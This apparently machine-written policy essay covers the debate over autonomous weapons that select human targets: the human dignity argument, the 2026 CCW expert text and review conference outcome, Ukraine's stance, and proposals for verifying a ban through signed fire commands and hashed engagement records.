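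Armies could use part of Arkin's idea now by putting a governor between the operator's trigger and the gun, with software that could block a shot but never start one. If the software detected raised hands, the gun would lock until the operator checked again and confirmed the shot. Sometimes it would lock while an attacker was throwing a grenade, which is a serious drawback if infantry depend on the gun but usually an acceptable one if the robot is working alone. The ICRC's proposal would allow this because a person would still select every target.

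### Killing by algorithm and human dignity

Some people would object to the robot even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines shouldn't hold the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor a life of their own to lose. In 2021 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic wrote that robots "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life", as quoted in The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*.

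One argument for forbidding these robots is that someone who kills a person owes him at least a moment's consideration as a person. If a gun fires because a patch of warm pixels scored above 0.8, nobody has considered him or had the chance to spare him. Soldiers occasionally spare people they could legally kill. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, didn't shoot at an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, whereas a robot would have fired without breaking any law.

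The usual reply is that conventional weapons also kill without individual judgment. An artillery crew never sees the men its shells hit, so it can't take pity on one who is holding up his trousers. Artillery killed most of the soldiers who died in the First World War, yet few people think that shelling an enemy trench violates dignity in a way that using a bayonet doesn't. And if a robot killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, the objector would be asking the civilians it could have spared to die so that other people aren't killed by a robot.

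Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that shelling men who are there now differs from giving a robot a standing order to fire. But the difference is one of degree, because an officer may also order harassing fire on a road and hit whoever is using it that night.

After this reply, dignity alone probably can't justify a ban to someone who doesn't already find the argument persuasive. For now, though, even a government that rejects the dignity argument entirely has a good reason not to let robots choose people as targets, because the robots can't recognise who is protected. If that changed, supporters of a ban who mainly care about mistakes could drop it, but those who care about dignity would still have to support it.

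The dignity argument also applies to remote fire when the operator accepts every alert, because he gives no thought to the person on the screen. Anyone who objects on these grounds to a robot that fires by itself should object equally to that operator.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of experts from member states spent three years drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" and adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

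The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the non-binding text a monumental result. As he described it to the preparatory meeting, the text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their users comply. (The transcript garbles the phrase, but several delegates repeat it.) It also covers how people exercise that control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

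The final text lost much of what campaigners wanted. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria's delegate said this paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. Brazil's delegate complained that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability. The text also did not recognise a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which is close to the first of the ICRC's two bans. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, the part an assessor would have found most useful.

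States also disagree about the meaning of the text they accepted. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye declared that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. On that reading, a commander who approved firing at the tree line an hour earlier might have exercised control over a shot he never knew about. A government that wanted a treaty could endorse the same text and believe that he had not.

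### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, cites the ICRC as saying that 163 states backed it, more than four fifths of the UN's members. The committee's 2025 resolution only asked the convention's members to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. Neither resolution could oblige the convention's members to negotiate.

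The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 November for its Seventh Review Conference. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. Campaigners had asked for a mandate to finish a protocol within one year, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). According to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of these three opponents could have blocked the proposal.

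The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on a softer verb, reported in English as "develop" or "elaborate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* attributes this account to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the expert group's mandate is to work in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

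This is some progress, since the experts previously had to list elements of an instrument and now have to produce one. But the states that objected in November can object again in 2028. Even if they dropped their objections, a new protocol to the convention would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only states that had accepted it. Anyone planning to buy or approve armed robots before about 2029 should assume that no new treaty will apply.

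States that want a ban could instead negotiate one through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. They would get a stronger treaty sooner, but probably without the United States or Russia. It could still have some influence on countries that don't join, because manufacturers sell to many armies and allies like to fight under common rules. But recent experience with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines is discouraging. Burkhalter notes that several countries have withdrawn from it.

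### Where Ukraine stands

LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one. The report doesn't specify which, and support is a much stronger commitment. The ICRC's total of 163 doesn't show how Ukraine voted in October either.

The position is fairly consistent with the army's desire for as much autonomy as it can get. Ukraine's military has said that it wants to keep human input in engagement decisions, and a protocol along the ICRC's lines would still let its robots drive themselves and shoot down drones automatically. The protocol would cause difficulty if Ukraine joined and Russia didn't. Russian robots could then fire at Ukrainian infantry despite jamming while Ukrainian robots held their fire, and Ukrainian commanders would probably press for the right to respond in kind.

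### Checking a ban when the difference is a setting

A robot that fires by itself can look exactly like one whose operator approves every shot. The two may have the same vehicle, camera, gun and even recognition software, and differ only in one line of a settings file. Inspectors therefore can't count robots that fire by themselves the way they count missiles.

The September definition makes the problem a little easier because it relies on a system's capabilities, which inspectors can test, unlike intentions. Before the experts adopted it, their chair stated for the record that it depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on its purpose or primary function. A robot with an automatic mode that its army has switched off would therefore still count as an autonomous weapon. Under the American directive, the same robot might escape senior review because nobody intends to use the mode.

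The chair also distinguished between groups and classes of targets. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have selected the target. If they name only a class and the machine chooses within it, the weapon falls under the definition. That clearly includes a robot that may fire at anyone who enters a tree line. It is less clear how to treat a robot that has recognition software and a motorised gun but would need an update to connect them. Counting it as capable would also bring in a great many robots already in service, while excluding it would let an army withhold the update until war starts.

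States won't readily let others read a robot's source code, which is the obvious way to check it. Türkiye declared that nothing in the September text should require anyone to share code or training data. Even full access would show only what was on the robot that day, because a soldier with a laptop can replace the software in minutes.

It would be better to build the robot so that it can't order itself to fire. The operator's control station would sign each command with a secret digital key, and a separate circuit at the gun would accept only fresh commands with a valid signature. An inspector could choose a robot at random, cut its link to the control station, put heated dummies in front of it and check whether it fires. Someone could still cheat by replacing the circuit after the inspection, or by having a computer at the control station sign commands with nobody watching. Replacing circuits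 takes work on every robot and leaves traces on the hardware, while automatic signing would be much harder to detect.

Records could help with that. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a scheme for using them in 2013.

1. For each engagement, the army stores the operator's video, the commands he gave and the time of each.
2. A computer turns this record into a short code, called a hash. Changing anything in the record would produce a different code.
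3. The army sends only the code to an international body. The code reveals nothing about the operation.
4. If somebody later alleges that a robot fired by itself, the body asks for that one record and checks that it matches the code.

An army could then no longer rewrite its records after a scandal. It could still fake a record at the time of an engagement, or leave the engagement out, so investigators would need evidence from other sources.

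Battlefield observations can provide some evidence that a robot is firing by itself. In the earlier example, an operator's shot arrived 1.3 seconds after the camera recorded the scene, so a gun that regularly hits people within half a second of their appearing is probably firing without an operator's decision. So is a gun that keeps picking new targets while its link is jammed. Slow fire doesn't prove that an operator is in control, because an army can add a delay to hide an automatic mode. Investigators would learn more from captured robots, which both sides obtain in a long ground war.

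A government determined to cheat could probably get past all of this, but a ban could still work. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely kept to it. However, few commanders felt they needed to blind people, whereas a commander who has lost contact with every robot because of jamming will strongly want the automatic mode.

The problem is far smaller within one army. A defence ministry owns its robots, can read their code and logs, and can insist that the maker leave out any function that selects people as targets. It can also keep the code for that function off the robots, so that enabling it requires a new software release and the ministry's signature, not just a sergeant's decision. None of this depends on the outcome of the Geneva talks in 2028 or on trusting Russia. The drawback is that the ministry's robots will sometimes hold fire when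 an enemy's would not, and a ministry that adopts the rule should plan its defences for that.
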